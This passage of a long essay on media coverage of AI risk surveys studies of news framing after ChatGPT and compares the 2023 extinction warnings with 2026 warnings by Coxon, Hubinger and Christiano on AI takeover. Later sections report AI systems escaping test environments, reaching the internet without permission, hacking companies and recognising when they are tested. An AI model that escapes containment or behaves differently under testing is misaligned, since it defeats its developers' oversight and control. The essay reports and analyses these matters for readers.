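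Ryazanov and colleagues do not count existential risk separately. What they class as a vague threat may be extinction or just a minister's promise to deal with "the risks of AI". Their articles stop one day after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, so they cover the months of the pause letter but miss nearly all newspaper coverage of the statement.

### How much of the rise was just more news about AI

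A reader can come across more danger in the news for two reasons: there may be more articles about AI, or a larger share of them may mention danger. Both happened, but not to the same degree. In the data of Ryazanov and colleagues, the average number of AI articles went from 132 a month to 842, a little more than a sixfold increase. (Their abstract calls it tenfold, which doesn't match the monthly averages.) Multiplying the number of articles by the share with a danger frame gives:

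- **Before:** 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 danger articles a month
- **After:** 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 danger articles a month

The number of danger articles therefore grew about seven and a half times. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the growth in AI coverage alone would have produced about 317 of them a month, which accounts for roughly 268 of the 327 additional articles, or 82 percent. The other 60 or so reflect a change in what journalists wrote about AI.

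How big this change looks depends on what a person reads. In articles about AI, the share with a danger frame rose from 38% to 45%. Someone who read whatever the sites published would have seen AI framed as a danger more than seven times as often, and might well have concluded that the press had become alarmed. But AI coverage as a whole grew sixfold, so any AI topic that kept its share of that coverage, such as AI in cooking, would also have appeared six times as often.

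The sevenfold rise is weak evidence for Bourne's view that the technology sector switched from selling excitement to selling fear. A wave of ordinary product news would have produced most of the rise, and she dates the switch to mid-2023, just as these data end.

The sixfold growth in coverage may be a little too high because the team found its articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT. But Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) found similar growth in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, using a media database to collect AI headlines from ten newspapers in five countries over the same twelve months. They found 273 headlines from before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 from after it, or 5.2 times as many.

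### Headlines

Headlines are a natural place to look for exaggeration because they have to attract readers in a dozen words and usually leave out the article's qualifications. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an early study by Roe and Perkins, who read 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. Roe and Perkins thought the coverage was sensationalized but more varied than simply positive or negative, and they noticed an effort to demystify the technology. They had no headlines from before ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell whether any of this was new.

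Sanguinetti and Palomo had earlier headlines, and they wanted to measure "AI anxiety" rather than positive and negative tone. They use the term for the unease caused by portraying AI as a sort of alien, opaque and independent of people. Their example is Harari's claim that humanity has "encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth".

They scored each headline on nine features and combined the scores into a single index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses overlapping measurements into a few numbers. A headline scores higher if AI is the grammatical subject, if AI does something people normally do, if the wording is uncertain or about the future, if it asks a question or addresses the reader, and if it names few people or places. Only one feature concerns bad outcomes. For this, the AI model GPT-4o judged whether the headline presented AI as something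 that could dehumanize people, escape their control, make them obsolete, or help someone discriminate, kill or steal.

After ChatGPT, the index rose by 10.6 percent overall. It rose by 61 percent in the five regional papers and fell by 7 percent in the five national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suspect that the difference came from experience in covering AI. The San Francisco Chronicle, the Manchester Evening News and the Münchner Merkur had published little about AI before suddenly publishing a lot, presumably without reporters who knew the subject. La Voz de Galicia doesn't fit this explanation, because it had covered AI steadily and its index still rose by 59 percent. But its index had started as the lowest of the ten, so a small rise was large in percentage terms.

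The index is a poor guide to doomsday coverage. An invented headline such as "Will AI plan your next holiday?" would score well on most of the features, though it has nothing to do with doomsday. "Geoffrey Hinton tells Toronto audience AI may end humanity" would lose points for naming a man and a city. The nine features are only weakly related, and the count of names tends to fall as the others rise. The decline in the national papers may mean little more than that they wrote fewer headlines of a certain style.

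Sanguinetti and Palomo also ran ordinary sentiment tests. After the release, negative headlines became 59 percent more common and positive ones 26 percent less common, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

### Counting extinction separately

Ryazanov and colleagues looked for mentions of AGI, the idea on which most extinction warnings rest. They expected a jump after ChatGPT's release, but the share of AI articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 2 percent (15 articles before and 100 after). Newspapers can discuss either AGI or extinction without mentioning the other, so this is only a rough indication of how often they covered extinction.

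*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the harms reported in 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified the 16,312 articles that reported actual or possible harm, summarized each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into categories. The existential risk category covered human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and a loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons.

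Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles about harm. Societal risks, mostly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, in 32.9 percent. Environmental damage was the least common of the six categories, at 1.9 percent. An article could fall into several categories. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3 percent of the 42,853 that the team started with.

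The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with 1,060 that two of them had assigned by hand, and kept only the categories in which it had identified at least 70 percent of the cases. In some of these categories, a third or more of its labels were wrong, though the wrong labels were often defensible. The true share for existential risk could easily be 5 or 10 percent, but no plausible error would bring it near 50 percent.

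These numbers don't fit well with the complaint that talk of extinction has pushed present harms out of the news. Jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination each got more attention than extinction. The environment got only about a quarter as much attention as extinction, which fits the complaint better. But the counts can't show what newspapers would have printed without the talk of extinction.

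The share of articles about harm that raised existential risk varied somewhat by place and politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* put it at 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America. It was 9.1 percent for outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rated as having a right-wing bias and 6.8 percent for those it rated as having a left-wing bias.

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). This time they used a list of risks with a single category for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which covered 20 percent of the American articles about harm. In left-wing outlets, the category mostly meant problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while in right-wing outlets it meant AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilization.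 The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations but don't count the two kinds of article, so the share of doomsday articles within that 20 percent is unknown.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics read these pieces and classified the main argument of each. In 31 pieces it concerned a short-term risk, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people because of racial bias in its training data. In 11 it concerned a long-term risk, and in the other 32 it did not concern risk. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after ChatGPT was released, but the increase was much steeper for short-term risks.

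Bruinsma and colleagues began by observing that much media attention since the pause letter had focused on extinction, so their own count may surprise someone who follows the international debate. However, they define short-term risks as concrete and long-term risks as hypothetical or existential, so a writer who expected AI to kill everyone by 2030 would count as worried about the long term.

The 11 pieces came from a narrow group of people. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of them, and no politician or charity wrote any. Computer scientists made fifteen of the academic authors' contributions, none of which was about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces, so one persistent person can evidently supply a good part of the national debate about extinction in a country the size of Sweden. Coverage may be similarly concentrated elsewhere. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier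 research on American and British news, which found that the ten most quoted AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars.

The next table puts the shares side by side. They look less contradictory once it is clear what each one is a share of.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles that mention AGI | About 2%, before and after ChatGPT | Articles that mention AI on 18 popular sites |
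| Allaham and colleagues | Articles that raise existential risk | 7.2% | Articles about harm from AI in 27 countries |
| Allaham and colleagues | The same articles | 2.8% | All AI articles they downloaded |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Pieces that argue about long-term risk | 15% | Swedish opinion pieces about AI |

The shares are highest on opinion pages, probably because people write for them when they have something to warn about. All the shares are small compared with the impression many participants took from the 2023 debate. One possible reason is that prominence depends on more than the number of articles. These studies count a front-page interview with a Nobel laureate the same as a paragraph on page 14, and none of them weights articles by readership.

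Discussion of AI risk shifted toward nearer dangers even on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky whose members were debating human extinction long before newspapers took an interest. The share of its AI risk posts that leaned toward tangible dangers, such as criminals using a language model to write malware, rose from about 28 percent in the year before ChatGPT to about 39 percent in the year after. The figures are rough because software sorted the posts and many dealt with both kinds of danger. But the direction is clear, and it partly contrasts with the trend on popular news sites, where unspecified threats were becoming more prominent at the same time.

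### What elite papers wrote before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that leading American newspapers covered AI cautiously. The 208 articles they coded appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the findings are most useful as a baseline for later coverage, not as a rebuttal of current complaints about AI hype.

The articles come from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and all focus on AI. Three graduate students coded them for 40 variables, including whether benefits or drawbacks dominated. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 percent. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present.

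Vicsek and colleagues use "hype" for positive expectations only, and they identify a hype phase only when there is both grandiose language and a rise in media attention. Neither was clearly present. Most articles contained no grandiose language, and where it did occur, it usually filled a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. Articles that described AI as a disappointment were more common. The number of articles about AI peaked in 2019, then declined until it rose sharply in 2023.

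Mentions of doom were even rarer. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity, and five mentioned massive job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, somebody was generally criticizing them. A writer in The Washington Post wondered whether people "might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but few other writers raised that concern.

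An article's tone varied greatly with the sources it quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, and in 12 percent of those that quoted no such people. The sources may not have set the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. Either way, before ChatGPT, readers mostly saw people who made AI praising it, which helps explain why their warnings in 2023 came as such a surprise.

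Earlier studies had similar findings. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in news about AI. But Bruinsma and colleagues report a study by Dennis Nguyen, who co-wrote *Disappointment or hype?*, in which 47 percent of articles about AI explicitly mentioned a risk. The articles predate ChatGPT, and the risks he looked for were cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data, so none of the articles he counted had to be about extinction.

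### Coverage up to 2025

The studies of ChatGPT's effect mostly stop in 2023, and the 27-country count stops in October 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers the period up to the end of 2025. Shen needed a daily measure of news about AI risk to test whether such news affects share prices. From 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles published between 2016 and 2025, Shen selected those containing at least one of 33 terms for AI and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty, such as "danger", "threat", "fear" and "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, particularly sharply after 2022.

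One article in thirteen is a lot, and it shows that the subject did not fade once ChatGPT was no longer new. But "risk" is an everyday word in a business newspaper. An article about a chipmaker that mentions AI at the top and the risk of higher interest rates further down would meet both conditions. To check for this problem, Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each of the 18 topics into which software had sorted the coverage, looking for real discussion of harm from AI. Four topics failed, with three such articles or fewer, and the others needed only five to pass. The 7.70 percent includes all 18 topics, so the share of articles actually about AI's dangers must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

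Shen then compared the vocabulary of the 14 remaining topics with the definitions of seven kinds of risk, from the same list that Allaham and colleagues used for their six countries. "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which would cover a loss of control, received a weight of zero. The comparison is too coarse to show that the Journal never took much interest in AI escaping human control. It works on broad topics, so a few dozen articles about extinction could go undetected within a topic about technology companies, and the collection includes an article about a "Godfather of AI" with "Human Extinction" in its headline. The labels are also imprecise, since peaks in the series labeled "misinformation" came mainly from news about AI laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments.

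The count with the most recent data measures how often AI and risk appear in the same article, not how often newspapers predict the end of the world. It ends just before the warnings of 2026.

### Why none of this measures exaggeration

Some of these researchers also judge the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues write that it went from seemingly balanced to "much more alarmist", but what they counted was sentences that present AI as a source of danger. If criminals had begun to use chatbots to write more convincing scam emails, a rise in such sentences simply reflected events. The researchers didn't compare the reporting with the amount of fraud, which they would have needed to do to show that it was alarmist.

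Sanguinetti and Palomo's index gives a headline a higher anxiety score if AI performs a human action in it, because they regard the autonomy of AI as a misconception. On that view, "AI finds flaw in bank's software" gives readers a slightly false picture. It probably did in 2022, but in 2026, when companies sell AI agents that work through long tasks without supervision, it may simply describe what happened. The index scores the headline the same way in both years, so a rise in a newspaper's scores could reflect more sensational coverage or more capable technology.

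A sober tone is not a sign of accuracy either. Some of the articles in the sample of Vicsek and colleagues told readers to expect less of AI and look forward to small, gradual improvements. ChatGPT came out five months after the sample ends. Anyone who relied on those articles would have been less prepared, at least for the next few years, than someone who believed the enthusiasts.

Counting could still detect one kind of exaggeration, in which a headline overstates its source. A researcher could take every headline about AI and extinction, find the interview or report behind it, and record whether the editor had made the claim stronger. Bareis complained of such headlines in The New York Times, but he gave examples rather than a rate. Calculating a rate would not require judging whether AI is dangerous. The roughly 1,180 articles that GPT-4o classified under existential risk for Allaham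 and colleagues would be a good place to start.

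## The extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026

Warnings in the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2026 brought the idea of extinction by AI to a mass audience. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that gave no probability or date. The 2026 warnings gave both, and came from people who worked at those companies or had just left.

The two episodes are a biased sample because they stand out for the attention they got. Most warnings, including some nearly identical to these, got little. The two episodes can't show what a typical warning is like, how newspapers usually treat one, or whether the danger is real.

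### A letter, an article and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They made much of their case by asking whether people should automate away all the jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or let machines spread propaganda. They gave no probability or date for any of these outcomes.

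Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave no date either. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and governments willing to enforce it by bombing data centers. The next day, people at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter read out his prediction.

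The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who ran three of the leading AI companies.

The statement is 22 words long and leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it and what anyone should do. The comparison with nuclear war is about priority, not likelihood. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent, which helps explain why so many people did. The statement is also hard to dismiss as exaggeration, because a critic would have to show that the risk is too small to belong on the list at all.

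### How the press reported the sentence

Most of the headlines stayed close to the text. The BBC's was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", The Guardian's was "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts", and The New York Times chose "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". None of them gave a date or said that extinction was certain, though the BBC and the Times left out the call to make the risk a global priority. TIME was more dramatic, printing "The End of Humanity" on its 12 June cover with a question about how real the risk was.

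An odder distortion appeared in a headline from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) makes the chatbot itself the threat, although the signatories hadn't mentioned ChatGPT and were worried about more powerful systems. The skeptical article under the headline was a report by the news agency AFP, which had interviewed Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of claims about AI. In South Africa, Briefly ran the same report as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, which doesn't mention the chatbot. A reader of CGTN's version could easily have concluded that the experts were silly to fear a program that wrote homework essays.

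These few headlines from well-known outlets show that the press sometimes reported the statement accurately, but not how often.

### From objections to Bletchley Park

Marcus had signed the pause letter in March but not the statement in May. He could imagine AI contributing to a nuclear war, for example if someone used it to cause havoc in the markets and the victims blamed Russia. "Extinction? I don't know", he said, according to Briefly. He also asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology.

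Other critics objected to both documents. The letter's first footnote cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models, and they promptly published a reply. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They also thought the talk of powerful digital minds hid who was responsible.

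On 27 June, the scientific journal Nature took a similar position in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served the technology companies and got in the way of regulating harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. They thought it also encouraged nations to race for an apparently all-powerful technology and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. The editors focused on the effects of such talk and spent little time on whether extinction was likely. Someone who thought it was could have accepted every harm on their list and still wanted to discuss extinction as well.

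About a week after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A few days before it opened, he said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people needn't lose sleep over it. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. They recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though without using the word "extinction", and also listed bias and privacy among their concerns.

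More than a hundred campaigners, unions and other groups called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out people already affected by AI. In a speech in London on the opening day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, described an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that wasn't existential for him. The signatories had used the word to mean human extinction. Her speech shows that a government could take part in a summit about catastrophe while arguing for attention to immediate harms.

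The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the warnings helped bring about the summit. Britain also had its own reasons for wanting a leading role in AI.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

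That sentence reports what other people believe. Coxon was in a good position to know, and colleagues soon confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system reliably do what people want. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

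*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't say it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. This also answers Marcus's 2023 question about why frightened people would keep building AI.

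On 9 September, Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN. Coxon told him that current models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people and drive them extinct, according to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*. The speed of progress alarmed him. He saw a very real possibility that within a year or two AI would begin to improve itself without human help, and that this would start the period in which Hubinger's estimate applied. When Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were lip service, Coxon said they were sincere. Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* quotes him as saying that the companies feel "compelled to race towards building a deadly technology" and reports that he said they would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace.

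Coxon therefore did make a request. The Daily Wire, which was hostile to him, summarized it as slower development and regulation at home and abroad. An international body is a general goal rather than a specific policy, though few people would expect a resigning engineer to have worked out the details.

On the same day, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire put Hubinger's figure to Hinton on the BBC's Newsnight. He called it "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball recounts the exchange in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

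Her reaction had a lot to do with the number. Researchers in the field had traded such estimates for years, but most people would expect no airline to be allowed to fly with a one in ten chance of death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds for the next generation of aircraft. The analogy conveys what people would tolerate, but it is a poor guide to where the number comes from. Boeing would have test flights and records of failures, whereas Hubinger was giving a personal judgment about something that has never happened. That makes the estimate less reliable, though it could be too low as well as too high.

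### Numbers and dates in the headlines

In 2023 the press had no number or date to get wrong. In 2026 it had several, and some outlets muddled them within hours.

Coxon's "end of the decade" meant about 2030. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, extended this to 2036, though the article quoted him correctly. Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, also attributed Hubinger's ten-year horizon to Coxon and called him a safety researcher, though he worked on pretraining. The later date in both headlines made the warning less urgent than Coxon's.

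That afternoon, on CNN's *What We Know with Max Foster* (2026), the anchor mistakenly told viewers that a second scientist, Hubinger, had put the chance of an apocalypse at "something less than 10 percent". Hubinger had said more than 10 percent. The network's AI correspondent gave the correct figure a minute later, but neither pointed out the difference.

Other headlines erred toward alarm. An i24NEWS headline quoted Coxon as saying that "the scenario in which we all die is coming soon", but according to the article itself, he said that the phase of self-improvement was coming soon and that there would be a chance of everyone dying during it. Coxon did not always discourage such readings. He told CBS News that AI development didn't look so different from "Terminator".

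The press also disagreed about how senior the speakers were, which can make the same warning sound more or less serious. Stanciuc describes Hubinger as "a serving executive", while Ball suggests that Hubinger and Coxon "might be mere foot soldiers". Leong describes Coxon as "leading pretraining efforts" at two companies, but Ball calls him a junior researcher. Marcus, who rejects the prediction of doom, thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level.

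### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

Paul Christiano's warnings are the most specific in either episode. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, where he developed the now standard method of training models on human feedback, and he later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, he joined OpenAI's board and said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

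Semafor also quoted him as warning that "most people could die". In the fuller version that Axios printed, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it "without more robust alignment", and says that most people could die if that happens. The shorter quote leaves out the part about how to avoid this.

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, hosted by Hinton, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during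 the transition, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. Wells's subheading, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a good deal stronger than Christiano's opening. Wells attributes it to the following night's lecture.

Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to control it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

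Christiano gave his numbers in a podcast interview the following week, speaking as a private citizen. On the current course, he saw a one in three chance that within a year there would be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. This is a capability claim. His catastrophe claim was lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the figure in the headline. If a takeover that soon would require such a system, the two estimates together imply that

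P(takeover, given the capability) ≈ 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3.

So he apparently thinks a system able to seize power would more likely than not fail to do so by the end of the year, perhaps because it would be under control or because it would need more time.

Christiano's estimate rises to nearly 50 percent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A steady risk of 10 percent a year would give a three-year total of only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. To reach 50 percent, the risk would need to be around 25 percent in each of the second and third years. Christiano evidently expects the danger to grow, though part of the gap may come from the condition attached to the longer forecast.

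His request was also more specific than anything from 2023. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now" and not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

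### Marcus, Ball and Lennard

Marcus (2026) responded to the CNN interview the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He believes Coxon's account of what people at the companies think. But he argues that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war or politics, and that predicting human extinction by machines partly means predicting a war. Even if machines become superintelligent, want to take over and can't be unplugged, Marcus says, someone must still explain how this leads to the death of every last person, and he has never seen the doomers do it with any sophistication. He doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually.

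His title contradicts a claim that neither Coxon nor Hubinger made, since both said "could" and Hubinger's estimate leaves up to a 90 percent chance of survival. His argument is better than his title, because it identifies a step that a warning of extinction needs and that Coxon's posts skip. It is much weaker against Christiano, whose main claim is about losing power. If machines ran the world and a few million people survived, a prediction of takeover would be right even though a prediction of extinction would be wrong. Christiano also says that people might die without a war because the environment stops being habitable, but he offers this as a reason to expect many deaths, not everyone's.

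The science writer Philip Ball objects to the way the discussion is framed more than to the numbers. In Prospect on 7 October, he argued that the AI industry had imposed the story on everyone else and that journalists had hardly asked where it came from, assuming that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He writes that Silicon Valley has spent years promoting the idea of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it.

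Ball is right that skill in building AI is limited evidence about the fate of civilization. His account of where the story came from is weaker. He traces it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, to Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a small institute that wants AI companies to stop. None of them worked in the AI industry. Hinton did, but he left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The industry didn't invent the story, though it may well have adopted it and profited from it.

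In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives think, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and New York was banning AI from classrooms.

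Coxon had already insisted that the executives were sincere, but this doesn't answer Lennard, because a sincere warning can distract people just as a cynical one can. A better reply is that the two kinds of worry may have helped each other. Business editor Nick Lichtenberg argued that anger about data centers had prepared the public for Coxon's message. If he is right, the warning benefited from that anger more than it drew attention away from it. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of doom warnings, but a few days of share prices are only weak evidence against the theory that such talk brings in investment. On the charge that the whole thing was marketing, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

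Newport reacted differently again in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, whose title treats Hubinger's statement as a threat, as if the company had announced a plan. A warning is hard to tell apart from a threat when the speaker works for a firm building the technology they are warning about. This was a new problem for the doomsayers, since Yudkowsky did not work for such a firm when he gave his warning in 2023.

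### What changed between the two episodes

| Speaker | What might happen | Probability | By when | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter signatories, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilization, among other harms | None given | No date | A six-month pause on training models beyond GPT-4 |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Everyone dies | The most likely outcome | No date | An indefinite worldwide ban |
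| Extinction statement signatories, May 2023 | Human extinction | None given | No date | Treatment as a global priority |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | "Could" | About 2030 | Regulation and an internationally agreed pace |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Over 10 percent | 2036 | Nothing in his post |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10 percent; nearly 50 percent if companies don't act | One year; three years | A halt to work on algorithms until companies can secure it |

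The later warnings are easier to check than the 2023 statement, which gave no date. Christiano put the chance of an extremely powerful system by the end of 2027 at one in three. People will know by then whether such a system exists, although its absence wouldn't by itself prove him wrong.

The evidence had changed too. In 2023, the warnings of extinction rested mostly on argument, along with surprise at how good GPT-4 was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI systems had broken out of their test environments and reached the internet without their developers' permission. CNN's correspondent added that they had hacked other companies. Coxon said models that know they are being tested, once science fiction, were "just a daily fact" of his work. A week after his resignation, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models, according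 to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

These incidents support part of the warning. They show that AI can do things its makers tried to prevent, which many people in 2023 regarded as fantasy. They don't show that it could take over a country, and Coxon considers the risk from current models low, according to i24NEWS. Outsiders also can't examine the unreleased models that frighten the insiders, so readers have to decide how far to trust the insiders' accounts. Axios made two compatible judgments in the same article, that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously.

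Ball complained that journalists hardly questioned them. This is true of the moment on Newsnight but less true of the press as a whole. Cooper asked Coxon about lip service, and skeptical articles by Marcus, Lennard and others came out within a week. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" that such old news could cause such a stir. But few of the reporters and critics asked the obvious follow-up question of how Hubinger arrived at 10 percent and not 1 or 40.

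Politicians' reactions changed the most between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Yudkowsky's prediction got a laugh at the White House. Within about two days of Coxon's posts in 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) tried to explain the difference in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

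He compared Coxon with two earlier researchers who had resigned over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Leike was far more senior and said much the same thing, so neither the argument nor the speaker's rank explains the gap. Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready for Coxon's message. Opposition to data centers had grown into a majority view between February and September 2026, which gave people who feared AI something specific to oppose.

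He also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, an "availability cascade". In this theory, by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more. Something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first can set off a cascade. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against him.

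There are too few cases for Lichtenberg or anyone else to separate these causes. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, public opinion turned, AI agents escaped from their test environments, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help pace development. Within hours of Coxon's posts, Hubinger publicly backed him. Any of these might have been enough. Coxon credited the recent cyberattacks.

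## How the public responds to catastrophic messages

Researchers have given people warnings about AI and then asked for their opinions. These studies involved fewer people than saw Coxon's posts, but they measured what people believed afterwards, which audience size does not. The warnings make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They do not reliably make people less worried about the harm AI already does, which many critics had feared they would. But when Americans had to choose which messages would move them to act, they put messages about jobs and children ahead of those about extinction.

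### Testing the distraction hypothesis

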